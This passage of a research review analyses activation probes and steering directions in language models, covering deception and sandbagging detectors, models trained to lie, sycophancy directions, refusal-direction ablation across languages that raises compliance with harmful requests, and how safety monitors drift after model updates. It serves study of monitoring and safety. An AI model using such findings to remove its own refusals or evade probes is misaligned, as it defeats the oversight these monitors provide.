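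But the added question may create much of what the cases have in common. An agent that sabotaged a program and one that left something out of a report both tell an explicit lie about their own behaviour when they answer "No". About three quarters of FIBS consists of conversations with such added questions. The probe may therefore detect false answers about oneself rather than something that fabrication and omission share. This is useful for monitoring, but it leaves open how the original acts of deception are related. FIBS also deliberately excludes statements that are misleading but true.

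The probes were still improving on one set of sabotage tasks at 153,000 examples, and every smaller sample had included all 28 sources. Estimating one common vector normally takes far fewer examples, so the probes may still have been learning additional signals. They may also have been learning to ignore irrelevant signals, and the more complex probes may have needed more examples because they had millions of parameters to train.

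Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial was a lie from one model and honest from another, so the text alone couldn't show which it was. For five of eight models the AUROC was at least 0.904. The lowest, 0.63, was for a model trained to sandbag in mathematics, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the sandbagging. The researchers suggest that without such an example the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie.

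### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

A truth probe can also score below chance because its training data never distinguished the truth from the answer the model was supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Expected answer |
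|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The secret bit and the expected answer are always the same there, so training on either label would produce exactly the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals the two labels are always opposite, so for this probe

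AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe that had learned the expected answer would therefore have a truth score near zero. If the model always gives the expected answer, we also can't tell from the data whether the probe learned that answer or the model's actual answer.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B on the game until it always lied to rivals. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at identifying the truth when the model spoke to rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the truth.

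Testing a probe on new conversations with allies doesn't show whether it will work on rivals. In Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both perfect on allies, but on the same conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Probes also don't always learn the expected answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969.

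Training on both kinds of conversation requires labelled lies, and here it also doubled the number of examples. Since the prompt contains the bit, the successful probe might only be detecting a copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the probe stayed at chance until layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, although none of the models lied reliably in that version.

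Negation caused the same kind of problem for truth probes trained only on affirmative statements. Jayabahu doesn't claim this, but aliasing might also help explain Natarajan and colleagues' AUROC of 0.374. In one of their examples, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. The model answered truthfully anyway, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe may have been responding to the departure from the role. FIBS partly avoids this problem. Many of its conversations pair both honest and deceptive first answers with both honest and deceptive answers to the added question, so neither the first answer nor the word "Yes" reveals the label.

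### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. If a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, although it can work out that the answer is 6, the agreement is sycophantic. If the user says 6 and the model agrees, the agreement is genuine. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, such as "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right.

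Difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise were computed on nine sets of arithmetic and factual questions. In a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but only 0.07 at layer 25. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout the model.

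A low cosine between the two kinds of agreement doesn't mean that the model has two mechanisms for agreeing. Suppose that agreeing moves the activation by a along one axis and being correct moves it by t along a perpendicular axis. If all four combinations are equally common, the cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement is

(a² − t²) / (a² + t²)

This gives 0.99 when t is 7% of a and 0.07 when t is 93% of a. A single agreement component could therefore stay the same across layers, and the change between early and late layers could come from the model computing whether the answer is correct.

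Steering experiments can provide stronger evidence because they test how the directions affect behaviour. Nearly perpendicular directions can contribute to the same decision, as some refusal directions may do and as Luikham's results suggest for deception. If two directions controlled one mechanism, pushing along either should change both behaviours. If the first direction changes only the first behaviour, the second behaviour might simply be harder to change. But if the second direction also changes only the second behaviour, that explanation fails. Cognitive scientists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two mental processes are separate.

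Vennemeyer and colleagues found this pattern. The table shows the average change across layers in the Qwen model, in percentage points.

| Direction | Change in its own behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |

Steering along each direction still worked after the directions of the other two behaviours were removed from the activations. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering for praise changed praise by 38.75 points and another behaviour by 7.89.

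The main experiment, though, is weaker evidence than it appears that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every correct claim and almost no wrong ones. The researchers increased sycophantic agreement and reduced genuine agreement. A single direction for agreement in general would have produced the same pattern, because strengthening it could hardly increase agreement with correct claims and weakening it could hardly reduce agreement with wrong ones. The evidence that praise is separate doesn't have this weakness. Praise had room to increase when the researchers increased sycophantic agreement, but it hardly did.

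A harder test, using common misconceptions, gives better evidence about agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour, and steering along the genuine-agreement direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as any other. In longer conversations, the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction, but the two had similar effects on how often the model changed its position.

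These results support at least two separate controls over agreement, but the controls need not be one for sycophancy and one for sincerity. Steering could also be selective if the underlying components were agreement and correctness. In the example with a and t, the sycophantic direction pushes the model towards agreement and away from correct answers. Both pushes increase agreement when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other when the user is right.

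### Sycophancy about facts and opinions

Sycophancy may also divide into parts in some models but not others. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on a fact with giving in on an opinion. In the paper's conversations, the model first corrects a false claim or takes a neutral position on an opinion, and the user objects. The response is sycophantic if the model then accepts the claim or adopts the opinion.

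| | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of the fact probe on facts / opinions | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinions / facts | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |

In Gemma, each direction also steered the other kind of sycophancy about as well as its own. In Llama, the opinion direction changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 11 points, compared with 22 for the factual direction. The factual direction changed opinion sycophancy by 19 points, compared with 59 for the opinion direction. The two kinds are partly separate in Llama, but each direction still affects both, even though the cosine between the directions is slightly below zero. With only one model from each family, it isn't clear whether the difference between Gemma and Llama comes from size, training or something else.

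Baez and colleagues also trained a probe on an equal mixture of the two kinds. In Llama, it had an AUROC of 0.92 on both facts and opinions, as good as the specialised probes, even though each of those did poorly on the other kind. So at least in this case, a probe trained on broad data worked well by covering two largely different signals.

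## Whether the directions are the same in every language

Researchers compute most safety directions from English text, but models often behave less safely in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of harmful requests in English and 56.6% of the same requests in Yoruba. This gap has at least three possible causes, which probes can help to tell apart.

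| Cause | Probe trained in English | New probe trained in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't understand the text | Low AUROC | Low AUROC |
| The concept has a different direction | Low AUROC | High AUROC |
| The direction is the same but the scores have shifted | High AUROC, wrong threshold | High AUROC |

Two languages could share the components of a concept but not its direction, or share the direction but not the threshold. These possibilities parallel the three levels of measurement invariance.

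### Which components carry over

*Minionese* compares 18 languages in four tiers, from those with the most training data, such as English and Spanish, to those with the least, such as Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers took 385 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and used a language model to write a harmless version of each that differs in only a few words. They translated the pairs into the other languages. In each of three models, they looked for five perpendicular refusal directions, as with the concept cones described earlier.

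Only the first direction separated harmful from harmless requests across languages. In Qwen, the gap between the two groups' scores on this direction was 9.7 in English and averaged 5.3 in other languages. Outside English, the gaps on the other four directions were close to zero or negative. The paper concludes that refusal is effectively one-dimensional across languages.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. If the gap is a difference between average scores, it is always zero along any direction perpendicular to the difference in means. A second refusal direction could therefore show no gap and still change the model's behaviour. Wollschläger and colleagues had tested each direction by ablation in English, but the researchers here fitted the cone to recorded activations instead.

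*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that, in Llama and Qwen, features for harmless requests were more language-specific than features for harm. The paper argues that this makes refusal harder to transfer between languages than harm detection.

### One refusal direction in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues translated the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 languages. For each source language, they discarded the harmful prompts that the model wasn't inclined to refuse and computed a difference-in-means direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then ablated this direction while the model responded to 572 harmful requests in each language, and used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals.

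Ablating the English direction made every model comply more in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to nearly 90% or more in languages where the models had mostly refused. Adding the English direction to Gemma reduced compliance to 0% in most languages. Even in Yoruba, ablation raised compliance from 57% to 87%, and addition lowered it from 58% to 28%. The directions were also nearly parallel, but the interventions are better evidence that the same mechanism controls refusal in these languages.

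If the control is shared, it is unclear why Llama 3.1 8B complied with 29% of harmful requests in Korean but only 2% in English. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, but on their measure, poor separation doesn't explain which languages are unsafe. They used the silhouette score, which is higher when activations lie close to their own group and far from the other. Llama's score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet it complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% of those in German.

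Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that the models answered some harmful requests because these scored too low to trigger refusal. The activations for these requests lay between those for refused requests and those for harmless ones. When the researchers shifted these activations by the average difference between answered and refused harmful requests, the models refused nearly all of the requests they had answered before.

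### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with very little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment in three more languages, using Qwen 2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Language | No intervention | English direction ablated | English direction added |
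|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

Adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova attributes this to a weak match between the model's representations of those two languages and of English. However, compliance also started at very different levels in the three languages.

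Suppose that the model refuses whenever a request's score exceeds a threshold, and that the scores of harmful requests are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every language. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful Belarusian requests from 24.7% to 1%, which would mean their average score rose by about 1.6, from 0.68 above the threshold to 2.33 above it. By the same calculation, the average rose by 1.4 in Bashkir, from 1.17 below the threshold to 0.23 above it, and by 1.6 in Tajik. On these assumptions, the direction worked almost equally well in all three languages, but Bashkir and Tajik requests started too far below the threshold for compliance to fall as low as in Belarusian. Adding a larger multiple of the direction in those two languages would test this explanation.

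Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik did much worse. Ablating the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English only from 5% to 6%, and ablating the Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that such directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. But the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, so it probably contained part of the shared direction.

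The likely problem is that a refusal direction is hard to estimate from requests that the model rarely refuses. The choice of layer may also matter. The Bashkir and English directions had a cosine of about −0.01 at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted them, but they were more similar at layers 35 to 40.

Neither Ivanova nor Wang and colleagues can rule out that a model misunderstood some requests. Both count every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, which would include a confused reply to a request in Bashkir.

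### Literal translations and local wording

Translated requests may also sound unnatural to local speakers. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected a literal translation of each request, then rewrote it to suit local idiom and circumstances.

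For each language, the researchers computed a direction q from harmful and safe prompts and compared it with the English direction r, before scaling either to length 1:

retained component = (r·q) / (r·r)

This is the cosine between the two directions multiplied by the ratio of q's length to r's. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen 2.5, it was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. The cosine there was 0.46. Dividing 27% by 0.46 shows that the harmful and safe prompts were about 0.59 times as far apart in Swahili as in English. All the other cosines were between −0.15 and 0.14.

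The local wording made little difference. The cosine similarity between directions from the literal and adapted versions was 0.95 to 0.996, partly because both used the same safe prompts for comparison. The models' average probability of giving a standard refusal was 1.05% after literal prompts and 1.15% after adapted ones.

Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't test whether adding the English direction would make the models refuse. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that steering with English activations restored refusals in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba, but backfired in some conditions. The near-zero cosines for Hausa therefore don't show that an English direction is useless in that language.

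The models' replies suggest that the failures have different causes. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it evidently understood the request. Qwen's replies in Amharic contained badly corrupted text. Models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the activations before the model assesses harm.

### Understanding a request without refusing it

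*Minionese* tests understanding more systematically by training a separate probe for harmfulness in each language. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85 in the first three tiers of languages, but in Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the fourth tier, they approached chance in late layers.

Refusal weakened in an earlier tier than probe accuracy did. On translated requests, Llama's compliance rate rose from about 8% in the first tier to over 70% in the third and fourth. Qwen complied with 96% of harmful requests in Swahili, a third-tier language. The models therefore seem to hold information about harm in third-tier languages without refusing, which the paper describes as a signal too weak to cross the refusal threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, much of that information is missing by the late layers.

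These probes can distinguish a lack of understanding from the other two causes, but not a different direction from a shifted threshold, because each probe learns its own weights and threshold. The researchers also measured angles between the subspaces spanned by the English probes and those spanned by the probes for other languages. The angles were 40 to 65 degrees in the first tier and close to 90 degrees in the fourth. But large angles, like low cosines between probes, don't by themselves show that the models represent harm differently in different languages.

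Script also affects whether a model complies with harmful requests, even within one language. The Aya model complied with 14% of harmful requests in ordinary Korean, but with 98% when the same Korean was written in Latin letters. A test in one script may therefore be weak evidence of how safe a model is in another.

### When a new threshold is enough

If only the threshold has moved, a few labelled examples in the new language should fix most of the problem. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) describes evidence of this from an earlier study of harmfulness probes in 23 languages, where resetting the threshold with a few examples from the target language recovered much of the lost refusal rate.

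Examples from one language can also help in another. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) added examples from one low-resource language to a classifier trained on high-resource languages. It scored the classifier by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. In Gemma, the average was 0.912 on the language that supplied the examples and 0.908 on other low-resource languages. In Llama, the corresponding averages were 0.804 and 0.628, so what the examples corrected was less widely shared across languages.

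However, a new threshold can't fix every failure. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* tested an English harmfulness probe in nine other languages. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the AUROC stayed above 0.98 even in Amharic and Swahili. Replacing them with harmless prompts from XSTest that look harmful lowered the AUROC by less than 0.04 in high-resource languages and by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource ones.

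AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a poorly chosen threshold can't explain these losses. The English probe may respond to dangerous-sounding topics in every language but detect actual harm only in languages the model handles well. Training a new probe on the same difficult prompts in Amharic would help show whether the model fails to represent the difference between the two in that language or represents it along another direction.

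### Judging the same claim in eight languages

The clearest attempt to separate the causes is a study of truthfulness, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026). Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues asked eight models whether 1,500 claims were true, presenting every claim in the same eight languages. They compared each model's answers with the predictions of a linear probe on its activations.

| Average AUROC | English | Seven other languages |
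|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 |

The models' verdicts were worse outside English by 0.046. About 0.026 of this also appears in the probes, so the activations contain less information about truth. The remaining 0.021 (the figures are rounded) comes from the models using the information they have less well. In Arabic, Llama 3B's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.523, close to guessing, while the probe reached 0.871. The model's activations therefore contained much information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

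Ahmad and colleagues tried to recover the unused information by making activations in other languages resemble English ones. At up to three layers, they applied

h′ = (h − μ_L)R + μ_E

where μ_L and μ_E are the average activations in the other language and in English. R is the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings 750 translated claims as close as possible to their English versions. Because it preserves all distances, the correction can't add information about truth.

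Together, the change of average and the rotation R raised the average AUROC outside English from 0.823 to 0.859, and Llama 3B's score in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. Applied separately, the change of average gave 43% of the improvement and the rotation gave 74%. The two effects overlap, but the larger effect of the rotation suggests that the problem isn't only a shifted threshold. When the researchers paired claims with the wrong translations before fitting R, the average AUROC fell well below that of the unmodified models, so the improvement depended on pairing claims that had the same meaning.

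This is good evidence that some directions differ between languages, but it doesn't show that the truth direction in particular does. The rotation aligns everything about the claims, so it could help later layers process names or relations as well as truth. It also helped some models very little. DeepSeek 67B, for example, improved only from 0.642 to 0.658 in Arabic.

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, studied Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English within a sentence. Singh created the Hinglish text by keeping Hindi grammar and aiming to replace 40% of the content words with English translations. Three models answered questions about short passages, and probes predicted whether each answer matched the reference answer. On Hinglish, probes trained in English had an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.939, and those trained in Hindi had 0.939 to 0.991.

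These figures are hard to interpret because of how the study labelled answers. An answer counted as faithful only if it shared enough words with the reference, so a correct answer in English could count as a hallucination if the reference was in Hindi. Fewer than 1% of Mistral's Hinglish answers counted as faithful, which leaves very few examples for estimating the AUROC. The probes may have partly detected the form of the answer rather than its truth.

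### Separating languages, models and prompts

Comparisons across many models can separate some of these effects without access to activations. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which found one dominant factor in responses to the MultiJail requests, also fitted an IRT model with separate terms for languages. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

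P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼ_L) − (βᵢ + γ_L + τᵢ_L)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The terms are:

- θⱼ, the model's general ability to respond safely, and δⱼ_L, how much that ability changes in language L
- βᵢ, the prompt's difficulty in English
- γ_L, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole
- τᵢ_L, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, which is a form of differential item functioning
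- αᵢ, the prompt's discrimination

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. For example, with α = 1, θ = 1.5 and β = 0, a model responds safely in English 82% of the time. If δ = −0.3, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5 in Swahili, the total is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, and the probability of a safe response falls to 62%.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Another model checked Grok's responses for signs that it hadn't understood the Bengali requests, which could have explained the difference. Only 2.2% reflected a failure to understand, and English remained 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than the low-resource languages.

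Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps τ, but it mattered in extreme cases. For example, a request to "hot-wire" a car was translated as a request to warm one. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI.

As in any such comparison, the equation can't fully separate a difficult language from models that are weaker in it, so the division between γ_L and δⱼ_L depends on the researchers' prior assumptions. The prompt-specific gaps depend on 40 anchor prompts, whose difficulty relative to the other prompts should be about the same in every language. In simulations where half of all prompts became harder in other languages, 60% of the chosen anchors were affected, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

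The equation also gives each prompt the same discrimination α in every language, which may be unrealistic. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted separate IRT models to 102 language models' answers to a mathematics test in 11 languages. Across pairs of languages, the rankings of questions by difficulty correlated at about 0.48 on average, but those by discrimination at only about 0.10. If the same is true of harmful requests, some of the estimated prompt-specific gaps may really be differences in discrimination.

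## Whether the directions survive a change of model version

A developer may train a probe on one version of a model, then update the model and keep using the old probe, which researchers call frozen. One common update is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data. Developers often train only an adapter, usually with a method called LoRA. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that they can keep separate or merge into the original ones. Another common update is quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely.

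### What an update can break

| What changes | Does a new threshold repair it? | Does a new probe repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The direction rotates | No | Yes |
| The concept moves to another layer or token | No | Only if the probe reads the right layer and token |
| The scores shift or spread out | Yes, for false alarms | Yes |
| The direction loses its effect on behaviour | No | No |

A threshold that fixes the rate of false alarms needs only harmless examples, while a new probe needs labelled examples of both kinds.

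Neither repair helps in the last row because both change only how someone reads the model. A model may stop refusing harmful requests while a probe still detects them perfectly. A frozen probe's score can also fall while the behaviour remains, as happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) when researchers fine-tuned models to lower a harmfulness probe's score.

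### Twelve updates and four probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe lookalikes from XSTest. Duan then applied the probes unchanged to updated copies of each model. The twelve updates were five kinds of quantization, three adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one adapter trained on a quantized model. Three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, so there were 21 updated models in total. With four detection tasks, six layers, and five probes per layer for each task, this gave 2,520 results.

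Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Separate adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged adapter | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a quantized model | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging made almost no difference, so the damage came from the training itself. Duan also concludes that training on a quantized model is especially harmful, but differences in training data could explain part of the gap. The quantized model's adapter was trained only on safety data, while the other rows average over adapters for general instructions, safety and privacy.

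The four probes lost very different amounts under the same updates:

| Probe | Original AUROC | Median change | Big drops | Estimated loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 31% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 12% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Unsafe requests among lookalikes | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 8% |

Changes in AUROC are hard to compare because a probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose a lot of its separation before its AUROC falls much. The last column converts the medians into distances between the class means, assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread. On this scale, three of the probes are fairly similar, and only the one for personal information is clearly different.

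In a smaller set of tests with three updates, the privacy adapter lowered the AUROC of the harmfulness probes by only 0.017, and the safety updates lowered it more. All three updates lowered the AUROC of the personal-information probes by 0.13 to 0.15. If all four probes relied on one shared direction, an update that damaged one should damage the others. The results therefore suggest that the two kinds of probe rely on partly different directions, although a noisier probe may also fail sooner.

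Duan calls the XSTest probe a monitor of refusal and compliance, and takes its stability as a sign that a behaviour can be retrained without damaging the probe that monitors it. However, the probe's labels record whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it, so the result provides little evidence about refusal.

### Predicting and repairing the losses

Duan tried to predict each loss from information available before the update, such as the property, the layer, the kind of update and how far apart the two classes were. For a kind of update absent from the training data, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of group averages. For a new model the advantage was much smaller, at 0.67 against 0.64, and there were only two models to learn from. In ordinary cross-validation, simple facts about the probe and the update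 gave a correlation of 0.67 by themselves, and adding all the other information raised it only to 0.70.

Retraining the probes on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so those activations still contained most of the information the probes needed. Another repair needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the frozen probe.

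Maps fitted by pairing each prompt with itself repaired all 111 of the damaged probes in a set of 216. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got above 0.70. That standard was lenient, but the typical results were much better. Harmfulness probes returned to an AUROC between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on the correct pairing.

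### Good rankings with the wrong threshold

Duan judged repairs by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, instead set each harmfulness probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it after the update. In 18 comparisons using 16 public updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but false alarms at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in another.

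The largest increase in false alarms, from 1.0% to 15.1%, came when Mistral 7B went from its base version to its chat version, while AUROC only went from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two versions of the chat model, the problem was instead missed harmful prompts, as the share caught fell from 74% to 37%. In terms of measurement invariance, these updates preserved the direction but not the threshold.

Most of the failures were in a group of nine comparisons that started from base models. In those comparisons, Shire and Kim gave the chat models plain text without the usual markers around a user's message, so the unfamiliar format may have caused part of the change.

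Explaining most of the new false-alarm rates required both the shift in the average score and the change in spread. Shire and Kim looked at 120 cases across the layers of the first group in which the rate had clearly changed. The shift alone accounted for the change to within a factor of 1.5 in 27% of these cases, and the shift and the change in spread together did so in 86%.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons of that group, but it did not always restore detection. For the Mistral base model and its chat version, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones had worked well for AUROC but did not reliably preserve the false-alarm rate. A flexible linear map left that rate off by more than a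 factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and a pure rotation did so in 13.

The median loss in AUROC from adapters was 0.037 in Duan's benchmark but about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's experiments, and Shire and Kim can't explain the difference. One possible cause is noise in the probes, since Duan trained each probe on at most about 600 prompts and read a single token, while Shire and Kim used 3,200 prompts and averaged over tokens.

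### Tracking the refusal direction

A probe can also keep working after its direction rotates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared base models with chat and distilled models derived from them (distilled models learn from another model's outputs). The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82), but the base models' probes stayed about as accurate. The amount of rotation didn't predict the change in accuracy. In the distilled models, directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, so the safety direction was not unusually unstable.

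In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. During training, they recomputed the difference-in-means direction for refusal and measured its cosine with the original direction at each layer. The direction drifted throughout the ten passes over the data, most sharply during the first. The drift grew with depth in the two Llama models, but was larger in the middle layers of Qwen 2.

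Du and colleagues suspected that this drift was one reason why fine-tuned models refuse less. To test this, they added a training penalty for changes in the activations' scores along the original direction. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of safety. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because the penalty preserves the scores as well as the angle. Later layers may depend on high scores along the original direction, regardless of whether the direction computed after fine-tuning has changed.

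Researchers also need to compare small drifts between versions with the noise in estimating a direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) re-estimated refusal directions from resampled prompts. The cosines between estimates were usually above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of Qwen3 8B after further training. A cosine of 0.75 between two versions of that model in those layers could therefore be noise.

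If refusal occupies a cone, a single direction might also move within the cone while the cone stays fixed. Asif and Amiri (*RefusalGuard*, 2026) therefore compared the whole subspace before and after training. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on just ten harmful examples, the subspace itself drifted as the model became less safe. Because this training was deliberately harmful, the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

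### Drift compared with behaviour

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) added a causal test. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety-related prompts, on which the model learned to give supplied answers, to imitate the original model's outputs, or both. They then ablated each finished model's own refusal direction. The table gives Mistral's result before Llama's.

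| Training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful requests answered | Refusals stopped by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 / 1 | 52% / 6% | 42% / 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 / 0.891 | 70% / 38% | −29% / 65% |
| Supplied answers added | 0.718 / 0.827 | 1% / 1% | 19% / 6% |
| Imitation added | 0.976 / 0.995 | 47% / 5% | 32% / 71% |
| Both added | 0.960 / 0.992 | 7% / 1% | 30% / 54% |

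The −29% means that refusals increased after ablation, but that model had refused only 15% of the test prompts to begin with.

In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with supplied answers rotated the direction by almost the same amount, but one of the resulting models answered 70% of harmful requests and the other 1%. The direction can therefore drift when a model becomes safer as well as when it becomes less safe, and the cosine between the old and new directions doesn't indicate which change occurred.

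Llama's 6% is harder to interpret. Refusal may now depend on several directions, or its direction may have moved away from the layer and token where the researchers always computed it. The model also refused every test prompt before ablation, so its tendency to refuse may have been strong enough to survive the loss of one component.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning changes where in a model the most effective refusal direction is found. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for this direction in two chat models and in five versions fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The best layer or token changed in all five. In the medical version of Gemma 2 9B, for instance, the best layer went from 31 to 21. But such a search can switch between two layers that work almost equally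 well, so repeating it on the same model would show how much of the change is noise.

They then strengthened refusal in a medical version of Llama 2 by building a direction into its weights. Before this change, GCG, an automated method for finding text that defeats refusals, succeeded 31% of the time. The original model's direction worked better than the medical model's own, reducing this rate to 4% rather than 25% when added at the same layer.

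Chhabra and colleagues found that the old direction responded more selectively to harmful prompts than the new one at the last token before the reply. But they had computed the old direction at that token and the new one four tokens earlier, so the advantage could come from the choice of token rather than the model version. Recomputing the new direction at the last token would show which explains it.

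### The same direction with a different effect

Two versions of a model can have directions with a cosine of 1 that play different causal roles. The activations at layer 12 depend only on the layers up to that point, so if fine-tuning changed only the later layers, the refusal direction at layer 12 would be identical even if the model no longer refused anything.

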